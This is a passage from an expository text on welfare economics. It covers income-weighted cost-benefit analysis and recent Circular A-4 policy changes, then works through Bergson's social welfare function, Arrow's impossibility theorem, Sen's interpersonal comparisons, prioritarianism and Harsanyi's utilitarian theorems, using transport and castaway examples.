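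It is also hard to find out who ends up with the benefit. If the night buses make a district easier to live in, landlords there may raise rents, and part of the £200 that seemed to go to a low-income tenant goes to a landlord instead. An analyst who adds up unweighted pounds can ignore this, because a pound counts the same whoever receives it, but one who uses weights has to trace who gains. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes into rents, wages and prices, but could not produce figures useful in practice.

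As a shortcut, the department had proposed assigning weights by type of journey, such as a long car commute, instead of by the traveller's income. The researchers preferred income groups because rich and poor people make the same types of journey, so an average for each type hides much of the difference that the weights are meant to capture. They also warned that weighted totals can rank schemes but can't be used in the usual way to judge whether a scheme is worth its cost, and that officials should not compare a weighted benefit-cost ratio with an unweighted one.

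In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulation for the president, briefly went further. Its Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed rules. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the November 2023 version allowed agencies to use income weights with an exponent of 1.4. Agencies still had to publish an unweighted estimate, but they could treat the weighted one as their main result unless it was less informative about welfare. This version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

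About a month later, on 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses separately from the main total, which is unweighted. In April, the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also withdrew the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes and reinstated the 1992 version. Trump's order also capped the total cost of new regulations, net of savings from repealed rules, at well below zero for that fiscal year. The cap does not count benefits, so it is not a form of cost-benefit analysis.

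Some critics of the 2023 weights objected to the whole idea. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* argues that the weights shifted official analysis from efficiency to redistribution, and that they assume everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. Robbins said nobody could test that assumption. Blomquist would allow weighted estimates as a supplement, but wants the main estimate to use conventional market values so that decision-makers can see efficiency and distribution separately. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes weights as correcting a bias, because the same benefit comes to fewer dollars when it goes to a poorer person. Unweighted sums also rest on assumptions about people, so the argument for publishing both totals seems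 stronger than the argument for either one alone.

Plain sums are least helpful for policies meant to move money. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want such rules excused from the White House's requirements because the analysis gives no useful guidance on them. A plain sum gives every transfer programme a negative value to society. A $100 benefit payment costs taxpayers $100, so the two amounts cancel and only the cost of administration remains.

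### One price for every life

Analysts also have to put a figure on safety, because leaving it out would in effect value it at nothing. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay £30 for it. The measure would prevent one death among them on average, and together they would pay £3 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The UK government calls it the value of a prevented fatality and stresses that it measures the value of small changes in risk, not the value of a life. People accept slightly more risk for money, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay, even though hardly anyone would accept £3 million to be killed.

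Richer people will generally pay more for the same reduction in risk. If everyone in the region would pay 0.1% of a year's income, the three residents would pay £10, £30 and £90. A strict sum of willingness to pay would value a prevented death at £1 million in the low-income group and £9 million in the high-income group. Governments don't do this. The UK government, for example, uses one figure for everyone, based on averages from representative samples of the population. In this region, that figure would be £4.33 million.

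Using the average for everyone is a way of weighting by income. When people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income, it gives exactly the same result as weighting each person's own figure with η at 1 and the average income as the reference. British transport analysts similarly use standard values for time on journeys outside work, so ten minutes of a surgeon's trip to the shops can count the same as ten minutes of a cleaner's. Officials who otherwise add up unweighted money are therefore already weighting lives and leisure time. Anyone who then applied income weights to these averages would be correcting for income twice.

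Whether using a single figure helps poor people depends on who pays. Suppose a safety rule for night buses cuts each low-income passenger's risk by 1 in 100,000 and raises fares by £20 a year. Using the average figure, the benefit is £43 per passenger and the rule passes easily. But these passengers would pay only £10 for the reduction in risk, so by their own judgement the rule makes each of them £10 worse off. If general taxation pays for the rule, low-income passengers gain, although most of them would rather have the £20 in cash.

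### Leaving distribution to the tax system

The usual defence of unweighted sums is that governments can help poor people better through taxes and transfers than through their choice of projects. The region could build the road, tax the high-income resident £250 and give the money to the low-income resident. Compared with doing nothing, the three residents would then gain £250, £150 and £200. With the buses they would gain £200, £100 and nothing, so all three would be better off with the road and the transfer.

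Taxes discourage work, which weakens the case for redistributing through them rather than through legal rules or public projects. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered this objection for legal rules in 1994. If the government consistently chooses rules that favour people on low incomes, people lose some of that advantage as they earn more, which discourages work just as a tax would. Redistributing through rules therefore discourages work and also makes the rules less efficient. The argument applies to public projects in much the same way.

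It does depend on the transfer happening. The council that chooses between the buses and the road doesn't set income tax, and the road passes the compensation test even if parliament never approves the transfer. Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael sensibly recommend a careful separate study of fairness alongside the cost-benefit analysis, but a study doesn't transfer any money. The tax office also knows people's incomes but not their working hours, so a £200 payment to everyone on a low income would give too much to those who never go out at night and too little to a hospital porter who would have paid £600 for a bus home.

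Hicks had another defence, which doesn't require compensation for any particular project. If a government always chooses the option with the larger total, different people will win at different times, and in the long run nearly everyone should come out ahead. This is reasonable when gains fall more or less at random, as when one road benefits the north of a region and the next benefits the south. But willingness to pay rises with income, so the same people have an advantage every time. Ten choices like the one in the example would give the high-income resident £4,500 and the low-income resident nothing, whereas choosing the buses ten times would have given the low-income resident £2,000.

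Arnold Harberger raised the most awkward objection to weights in 1978, when he showed how much waste they can justify. With η at 1, a pound counts nine times as much for the low-income resident as for the high-income resident. A scheme that takes £100 from the high-income resident and delivers £12 to the low-income resident therefore counts as an improvement, even though £88 is lost. At the UK government's exponent of 1.3, delivering £6 would be enough. Most people would not vote for such a scheme, including many who want more redistribution.

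The weights may still correctly measure how much the £12 matters. The scheme looks foolish because taxes and benefits could surely deliver more than £12 out of £100, so an analyst should compare it with those as well as with doing nothing. The same comparison helps with the two transport projects. Choosing the buses over the road gives the low-income resident £200 and costs the other two £500, or 40p delivered per pound given up. If the government can and will deliver more than 40p per pound through taxes and benefits, then the road with a transfer is better for all three residents. If it won't, the low-income resident gets £200 from the buses and nothing from the road.

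## Building a social ranking from individual preferences

Before a council can rank the buses and the road, someone has to decide how much each resident's gain counts. In 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson proposed that economists write such value judgements as a mathematical function, so that everyone could see them.

### Bergson's function

Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, treated a community's welfare as a number that depends on everything that might affect it, such as what each person consumes and how much each person works:

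welfare = E(x)

Here x fully describes an outcome, and the function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters. In their textbook chapter *Social Welfare Orderings* (1984), Boadway and Bruce start from a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes and use the function to represent it.

Bergson then added the assumption that any Pareto improvement, judged by people's own preferences, leads to a better outcome. The function now takes a narrower form:

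welfare = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

Each U is a number giving an outcome's place in one person's ranking, and W rises whenever any U rises. The U's don't have to measure satisfaction. If we renumber one person's ranking, we also change W so that the social ranking of outcomes stays the same.

This separates two value judgements that economists had often run together. The first is that people's preferences about their own lives count, and the second is about the ideal distribution of welfare. Suppose one person would give up two loaves for a bottle of wine and another would give up a bottle for one loaf. Both can gain by trading, so anyone whose W rises with each person's position wants such trades to happen. The second judgement determines how W balances one person's gain against another's loss. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Bergson showed that rival schools of economists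 agreed on most conditions of the first kind and differed mainly about distribution. Robbins had wanted economists to keep ethics apart from their findings, and Paul Samuelson, in his 2004 memoir of Bergson for the National Academy of Sciences, credits Bergson with making clear how to do it.

Samuelson had made the function famous in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He held that an economist can take anyone's stated ethical view and work out which policies it favours. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2021), in *Individualism and Ethics*, add that Samuelson's own ethical views went beyond individual welfare, although he developed much of the standard theory based on it.

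But neither Bergson nor Samuelson specified what form W should take, and Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, defend the function against its critics but still call it useless for policy decisions, because its shape is unspecified beyond the Pareto condition. In the transport example, the road has the higher unweighted total in pounds, while the buses have the higher income-weighted total. Both totals rise when any resident gains, so a council could use either and say it was following Bergson.

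### A vote that goes in circles

Kenneth Arrow instead asked how to derive a society's ranking from its members' rankings when nobody is entitled to supply the value judgement. The obvious method is a majority vote. The low-income resident prefers the buses and the other two prefer the road, so the road wins by two votes to one.

Now add a third option, a network of cycle lanes that would take space from the streets where high-income residents drive. Suppose the residents rank the options like this:

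| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income resident | Buses | Cycle lanes | Road |
| Middle-income resident | Cycle lanes | Road | Buses |
| High-income resident | Road | Buses | Cycle lanes |

The road still beats the buses. The buses beat the cycle lanes because the low-income and high-income residents prefer the buses. But the cycle lanes beat the road because the low-income and middle-income residents prefer the cycle lanes, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

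The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow thought that a real one had recently occurred in the US Congress, whose members had to choose between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

When there is a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the council votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, the cycle lanes win if the first vote is between the buses and the road. Arrow later gave this dependence on voting order as his reason for requiring a consistent social ranking, after Buchanan had objected that groups need not be rational.

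### Arrow's four conditions

Earlier writers had studied one voting method at a time. Arrow considered every possible rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and returns a social ranking. Ties are allowed in both. The social ranking must cover every pair of options, and it must be consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

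1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking places it higher.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If everyone ranks two options the same way in one combination of rankings as in another, the social ranking of those two options is also the same in both.
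4. **Nondictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the social ranking, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. (In 1950 he used two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. One was that an option can't fall in the social ranking because people have come to like it more, and the other was that no social preference is fixed in advance.)

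### How the proof works

A group is decisive over a pair of options if society ranks the first above the second whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the group of all individuals is decisive over every pair. The proof shrinks this group to a single person in two steps.

The first step shows that a group that can decide how society ranks one pair of options can decide every other pair too. Suppose society ranks the buses above the road whenever everyone in a certain group does, even if everyone outside the group prefers the road.

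1. Let the group's members rank the buses first, the road second and the cycle lanes third. Let everyone else put the road first, with the other two options below it in either order.
2. Society ranks the buses above the road, because the group gets its way on that pair. It ranks the road above the cycle lanes, because everyone does.
3. So, by consistency, society ranks the buses above the cycle lanes.
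4. We assumed nothing about how outsiders compare the buses with the cycle lanes, and by independence their views about the road can't affect this pair. So the group is decisive for the buses over the cycle lanes.

Similar arguments extend the group's power to every other pair.

The second step uses the rankings in the table. Suppose the low-income and middle-income residents are decisive together. Both prefer the cycle lanes to the road, so society does too. There are now two possibilities for the buses and the road:

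- Society ranks the buses above the road. Only the low-income resident prefers the buses, so that resident has prevailed against everyone else. By the first step, the low-income resident alone is decisive over every pair.
- Society ranks the road at least as high as the buses. The cycle lanes rank above the road, so they also rank above the buses. Only the middle-income resident prefers the cycle lanes to the buses, so that resident alone is decisive over every pair.

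In a larger society, we split a decisive group into two parts, give each part one of the first two rankings in the table, and give everyone else the third. One of the parts must then be decisive. We can repeat this with the decisive part until only one person is left, and that person is a dictator. The same rankings that make majority voting cycle can therefore be used to prove that any rule that meets the first three conditions has a dictator.

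### Giving up a condition

Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations, counting ties, and many of these may never occur. If residents disagree only about how much to spend on night buses, each may have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd, and that the median voter's favourite comes first. This is a good reason to relax unrestricted domain where preferences follow this pattern. The three transport options can't be arranged on a line to fit it, because whichever one we place in the middle, somebody ranks it last.

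Discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this kind of structure, according to research by Christian List and colleagues cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Self-interest doesn't provide it, because, as Arrow pointed out, when there are two or more goods to share out, self-interested people could rank some distributions in any order.

Weakening the consistency requirement so that it applies to strict preferences but not to ties also helps little. Allan Gibbard showed that this replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member can veto any social preference.

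Few people want to give up weak Pareto. Without it, a ranking copied from a sacred text would meet the other three conditions while ignoring what everyone wants. But Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto can conflict with letting people decide their own private matters, since other people may have preferences about those too. Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, goes further and argues that anyone who recommends policies must construct a welfare function without regard to the Pareto conditions. He reasons that people who recommend a policy on principle are committed to overriding preferences that conflict with the principle. This seems right about preferences over how society should be run, but it threatens weak Pareto less when the preferences are only about residents' own journeys.

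Nondictatorship seems hard to dispute, although the technical term "dictator" can mislead. The encyclopedia imagines a committee of three that includes Zelig, who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is therefore on the winning side of every majority vote and counts as a dictator, despite having no influence. This can happen only because Zelig's habit limits which combinations of rankings can occur, whereas under unrestricted domain a dictator prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

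The remaining condition, independence, is the most doubtful of the four. The Borda count, a common voting method, violates it. With four options, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. Suppose the council adds a car park to the list. The low-income resident ranks the buses first, then the road, the cycle lanes and the car park. The other two rank the road first, then the buses, the cycle lanes and the car park. The road gets 11 points and the buses get 10. If the low-income resident now moves the road to the bottom, the road drops to 9 and the buses win, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

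The low-income resident may have moved the road down because it really is the worst option, or only to help the buses. When people complained about such tactics, Borda is said to have replied that his method was for honest people. Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that voting methods without it are open to gross manipulation.

That is a reason to want independence in elections, but tactical voting matters less to an analyst who already has good evidence of people's preferences. Arrow's own argument for independence was that if a candidate dies after the ballot, the choice among the others shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead one. Critics have noted that in this example an option disappears while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas the condition concerns changes in preferences. By 1967 Arrow thought the condition was stricter than desirable.

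### Does the theorem apply to Bergson's function?

Arrow concluded in 1950 that nobody could construct a Bergson function that met his conditions for every set of individual tastes. Ian Little replied in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason for the new ranking to resemble the old one. Bergson's *On the Concept of Social Welfare* (1954) discussed the theorem's importance for political theory separately from its importance for welfare economics. Samuelson drew the same distinction more sharply in 1967. He admired the theorem as a contribution to "mathematical politics", but said that Bergson's function needed only one of the 2,197 possible combinations of rankings, though it could be any of them.

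In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, answered with theorems that use only one combination. They replaced independence with a condition called neutrality. If everyone ranks A against B in the same way as they rank C against D, then society must also treat the two pairs alike. A dictator follows quickly when there are two people with sufficiently varied preferences:

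1. Start from some outcome, and consider all the outcomes that are better for the first person and worse for the second.
2. By neutrality, society must rank all of these above the starting point, all below it, or all level with it.
3. They can't all be level with it, because some of them are better for both people than others are.
4. If they are all above it, the first person always prevails. If they are all below it, the second person does.

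Samuelson replied in 1977 with an example about dividing chocolates. Suppose one person has 100 chocolates and another has none, and we think it would be better to move 50 of them to the second person. The first person prefers the original distribution and the second prefers the change. They would have the same preferences about moving all 100, so neutrality requires us to approve of that too. Samuelson objected to this, writing that a person need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

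Kemp and Ng responded that neutrality only expresses the idea that nothing but individual rankings counts. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that this is wrong. Neutrality would follow if W stayed fixed when we changed the numbers representing people's rankings, but Bergson and Samuelson had always let W change too. Fleurbaey and Mongin also think Samuelson chose a poor defence when he insisted on a single combination of rankings. As Sen pointed out, if that combination could be any one, the function has to exist for all of them. The main question is whether the social ranking for one set of tastes must constrain the ranking for another, and Bergson's function imposes no such constraint. Arrow accepted in 1983 that non-dictatorial Bergson functions exist.

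Fleurbaey and Mongin describe a function for ranking distributions, based on work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. Suppose Ann and Bob share 100 loaves and 100 bottles. Ann thinks her share is as good as 40 loaves and 40 bottles, so she scores 40%. Bob thinks his is as good as 30 of each, so he scores 30%. The function ranks distributions by the lowest score, so a change that left Ann at 38% and Bob at 35% would be an improvement. The scores use only each person's own preferences, without comparing how satisfied they are, and neither person is a dictator. The function violates independence because Ann's score depends on how she compares her share with other bundles she doesn't have.

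It also contains value judgements that Ann and Bob might reject, such as the decision to look only at the lowest score. If Ann prefers a different function, they need a way to choose between the two. Arrow noted this in 1950 when he described his own kind of rule as, in effect, a method for choosing a Bergson function. The theorem is therefore a problem for people who want to derive a definition of "value to society" from everyone's rankings without adding a judgement of their own, but it doesn't show that the term can't be defined.

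### What rankings leave out

The Pareto test doesn't rank the buses against the road, and a majority vote picks the road. Neither method accounts for how much each resident would gain or lose. The middle-income resident would pay £50 more for the road than for the buses, but the vote would be the same if the difference were a penny. Suppose the low-income resident would pay £5,000 for the buses instead of £200, because keeping a job that finishes at 2 a.m. would be impossible without them. Total willingness to pay would then favour the buses by £5,100 to £600. The road would still win the vote by two to one, and the Pareto test would still not rank the two options, because one resident prefers the buses and two prefer the road.

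Even if a voting rule could meet all of Arrow's conditions, it would treat weak and strong preferences alike, because both can produce the same rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences on purpose, since he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Borda's method gives a rough indication of strength, because a voter may strongly dislike an option they rank near the bottom of a long list, but this indication depends on which other options are on the list.

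Residents could instead grade each project on a scale from "excellent" to "terrible". Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that, with an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade meets versions of all four conditions adapted to grades. But this requires each grade to mean much the same thing to everyone. If one resident uses "terrible" for a ruined livelihood and another for a slow drive to the airport, the grades carry no more information than the rankings did, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Sen found more generally that many reasonable rules become available once we can compare one person's gains and losses with another's.

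## Formulas that compare one person's welfare with another's

Sen traced Arrow's theorem to the fact that Arrow had left out any comparison of one person's welfare with another's. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he replaced people's rankings with numbers for how well off each person would be under each option, and asked which comparisons between those numbers a formula needs.

Measuring each person's welfare more precisely doesn't help on its own. Even if we learned that the low-income resident would gain twice as much from replacing the cycle lanes with the buses as from replacing the road with the cycle lanes, the impossibility would remain. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that comparing two such gains involves at least three options, and independence doesn't let a third option affect the ranking of the other two.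 Comparing welfare between people does help, and according to Sen it is enough to know who is better off than whom.

### Levels, differences and ratios

In *Welfare-Consequentialism and Social Policy*, Semple imagines three castaways who must live together on either a beach or a plateau. The numbers are their lifetime welfare.

| | Beach | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Frances | 8 | 3 |
| George | 3 | 4 |
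| Harriet | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 |
| Lowest | 2 | 3 |

The two simplest formulas disagree about where they should live:

sum: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

minimum: W = the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

To apply the minimum rule, the castaways have to compare levels of welfare. They must know that Harriet on the beach would be worse off than Frances on the plateau, but not by how much. The sum requires them to compare differences in welfare. They can apply it without knowing who is better off than whom, as long as they know that Frances would gain more from the beach than George and Harriet together would lose.

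We can check this by changing the numbers. If we subtract 3 from both of Frances's scores, the beach still has the larger sum, by 10 to 8, but her score for the plateau is now the lowest of all, so the minimum rule switches to the beach. If we instead replace 2, 3, 4 and 8 with 0, 5, 7 and 8, the scores keep their order and the minimum rule still selects the plateau, but the plateau now also has the larger sum, by 19 to 13.

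Ranking individual gains and losses isn't quite enough for the sum. Frances's gain could be larger than George's loss and larger than Harriet's, but smaller than the two combined. Roberts shows how another option can settle this. Suppose Harriet would prefer a valley to the plateau by exactly as much as George prefers the plateau to the beach. Harriet then prefers the valley to the beach by an amount equal to the combined loss, and the castaways can compare Frances's gain with that.

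The kind of comparison available also limits the choice of formula. If we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, Arrow's conditions (restated for numbers) require a weighted sum, and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. If we can compare only levels, a rule that treats everyone alike must depend on the welfare at a single rank, such as the lowest or the middle. Adding the mild requirement that worse-off people count at least as much as better-off people means that rank must be the lowest.

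Robbins doubted that anyone could compare different people's welfare scientifically. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we make such comparisons whenever we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. We often get them wrong, especially for people from unfamiliar cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Rough comparisons are often enough. Sen points out that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's welfare on one exact scale.

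### Giving priority to the worse off

Between the sum and the minimum lies prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Its formula adds up transformed welfare levels:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always rises, but more and more slowly (mathematicians call it concave). Economists most often use the isoelastic function, which has one parameter, α (alpha), for inequality aversion:

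g(u) = u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or the natural logarithm ln(u) when α is 1

The formula requires welfare to be positive. It gives one more unit of welfare for a person at level u a weight of u^(−α), so in the beach example a unit for Harriet counts 4^α times as much as a unit for Frances. The two units count equally when α is 0, but Harriet's counts four times as much when α is 1 and about a million times as much when α is 10.

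| α | Beach | Plateau | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum) | 13 | 11 | Beach |
| 0.5 | 11.95 | 11.46 | Beach |
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.83 | Plateau |
| Infinity (the minimum) | 2 | 3 | Plateau |

The tie occurs because 8 × 3 × 2 and 3 × 4 × 4 both equal 48, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Doubling everyone's welfare preserves the tie. Adding 1 to everyone's welfare breaks it, because the products become 108 for the beach and 100 for the plateau, even though the order of the welfare levels and the differences between them stay the same. The isoelastic function therefore requires comparisons of ratios, which make sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero.

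Without such a zero, formulas can't respond to how extreme inequality is. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks welfare levels of 8 and 14 equal to 10 and 10. If only levels and differences have meaning, the rule must also rank 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, equal to 10 and 10. The isoelastic function with α = 2 ranks 9 and 12 above 10 and 10, but 6 and 18 below it.

As α approaches infinity, the isoelastic function gives the same ranking as leximin, which improves on the minimum rule by breaking ties. The minimum rule depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person. In the transport example, the low-income resident gains nothing from the airport road, so the minimum rule ranks it equal to building nothing. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next worst off, then the next, and so ranks the road above building nothing.

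### Two reasons to favour the poor

The isoelastic function has a second use, which causes a good deal of confusion. Economists also use it to describe how much welfare a person gets from income:

u(y) = y^(1−η) ÷ (1−η), or ln(y) when η is 1

An extra pound then adds y^(−η) to welfare. Dividing this by the value of an extra pound at a reference income gives the weights used in official appraisals, (reference income ÷ own income)^η.

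With η at 1, the low-income resident's gain from the buses is ln(10,200 ÷ 10,000), or 0.0198. The other gains follow in the same way:

| | Night buses | Airport road |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income resident | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Middle-income resident | 0.0033 | 0.0050 |
| High-income resident | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Sum | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The buses rank above the road. They would still do so if the low-income resident gained only half as much welfare as the others from the same percentage rise in income, so a rough comparison of the residents' welfare is enough here. The buses also rank higher under the minimum rule, because they leave the worst-off resident with the equivalent of £10,200, while the road leaves that resident with £10,000.

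This sum favours the low-income resident only because money does more for people who have little of it. It leaves out the second reason, that gains in welfare matter more when they go to badly off people, because it counts every unit of welfare equally. Life satisfaction scores separate the two reasons, since they already reflect how much each project does for each resident. The road adds 0.08 points in total and the buses add 0.07, so the sum favours the road. If we give gains to badly off people more weight by applying the isoelastic function to the satisfaction scores, the buses rank higher once α exceeds about 0.4.

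The two reasons can also favour different people. A rich person in constant pain gets little from an extra £100, so the first reason doesn't support giving them money. The second reason strongly supports offering them a better painkiller.

An inequality index can hide which reason it reflects. The three residents have an average income of £43,333. With η at 1, total welfare would be the same if each had £30,000, so it would be worth losing up to 31% of all income to make incomes equal. Economists often read such a percentage as a measure of aversion to inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who adds up welfare has no aversion to unequal welfare, and that the 31% reflects only a belief about what money does for people. Estimates of α have the same problem if they come from survey questions only about incomes.

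Prioritarians also differ from egalitarians, who care about how people fare relative to one another. If Frances became as miserable as Harriet and nobody gained, an egalitarian could say the change was good in one respect, but a prioritarian would see nothing good in it. Derek Parfit, who distinguished the two views, called this problem for egalitarians the levelling-down objection.

Prioritarians who use the isoelastic function have to decide what level of welfare counts as zero. With α at one third, the road ranks above the buses if a satisfaction score of 0 means zero welfare, but below them if a score of 2 does.

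### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that welfare should be added up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises about risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them in terms of lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome:

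1. **Individual good.** For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. Roughly, it is complete and consistent, and mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order.
2. **Overall good.** The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the same theory.
3. **Pareto.** If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

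The first premise lets us assign numbers to outcomes so that the better lottery for a person is always the one with the higher expected number. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If we give a person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1, an outcome gets 0.7 when it is just as good for them as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

Harsanyi's theorem states that overall good must then be a weighted sum of these utilities. An example shows why:

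1. A coin toss will give Ann 4 and Bob 0, or Ann 0 and Bob 4. Each has an expected utility of 2.
2. Another option gives both of them 2 for certain. It is exactly as good as the toss for each of them, so by the third premise it is as good overall.
3. By the second premise, the toss has an overall value halfway between those of its two possible outcomes.
4. So the overall value of (2, 2) must lie exactly halfway between those of (4, 0) and (0, 4).

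The same reasoning applies to other outcomes and probabilities, and only a weighted sum always passes the test. A sum of square roots fails because it gives (2, 2) a value of 2.83 and each of the other outcomes a value of 2. Anyone who gives priority to people with low utilities must therefore reject one of the premises. Many reject the third and say that the certain option is better overall, even though the toss is just as good for Ann and just as good for Bob.

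Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only available kidney, and it would be equally good overall to give it to either. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Most people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. John Broome added another option, an even chance that both get a kidney or neither does. This would give each person the same prospects as the toss and also leave them equal afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to construct a rule that ranks all these options in the intuitive order.

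A common reply saves the theorem by treating "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because nobody considered Bob" as different outcomes, and holding that unfair treatment makes the second worse for Bob. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever they dislike a conclusion, the premises no longer rule anything out, so defenders must limit which differences count.

Harsanyi's third premise becomes doubtful when people disagree about the facts. Two residents may both favour a gamble only because each is sure of a different result, and at least one of them must be wrong. If people assign different probabilities to outcomes, the theorem becomes an impossibility result.

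### What the theorem's numbers measure

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people's good varies with risk and need not measure how much welfare an outcome contains. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, for example, then the sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of welfare, which is the isoelastic function with α at 0.5. A prioritarian who interprets utility this way could accept all three of Harsanyi's premises.

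In 1976 Sen argued that judgements about welfare can come from introspection and don't have to be inferred from choices between gambles. Harsanyi saw no benefit in refusing to call the numbers welfare while still using them to choose policies, and in 1977 he dismissed this as a "camouflage operation".

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is largely about the word "welfare". Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but "twice as large a gain" had no exact meaning. On this view, Harsanyi gave "welfare" a precise meaning it had lacked, and there was no independent quantity for him to get wrong. Broome proposed instead that amounts of good get their meaning from ethical judgements about which benefits count for more. Nebel quotes and rejects this proposal, and thinks there is some independent way to compare people's well-being.

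Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start with someone who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. If that person extends the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the formula in Harsanyi's theorem is a weighted version of the same total. This connects the theorem to utilitarianism without defining welfare as von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. But it gives a prioritarian no reason to start from total welfare.

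Greaves's defence works best if no rival measure of welfare is available. A council with life-satisfaction scores has a rival measure, so it would have to choose between two quantities that are both called welfare. Bridgman warned of a similar problem with length.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, the new numbers describe her good just as well, and we can divide her weight by ten to keep the same overall ranking. Giving Ann and Bob equal weights is therefore meaningful only if we can compare her gains with his. Greaves accepts this objection, so even a successful defence of Harsanyi doesn't remove the need for the comparisons Sen called for.

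### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had offered another argument in 1953, in which an observer ranks societies while having an equal chance of becoming anyone in them. An observer who maximises expected utility will prefer the society with the highest average utility. Everyone's utility gets equal weight because the chances are equal, whereas the later theorem does not establish equal weights.

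Rawls also asked people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". In his version, they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and they must live permanently under the basic institutions they choose. He argued that they would instead choose to make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls measured positions by "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, which are useful whatever a person's aims are, so his rule is not strictly about welfare.

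In 1975 Harsanyi replied that no sensible person lives by the minimum rule. Someone who followed it would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago and keep a dull one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls could accept the example, since he meant the rule for choosing basic institutions, not jobs. But it is still hard to see why a tiny risk to one position should outweigh any gain to all the others.

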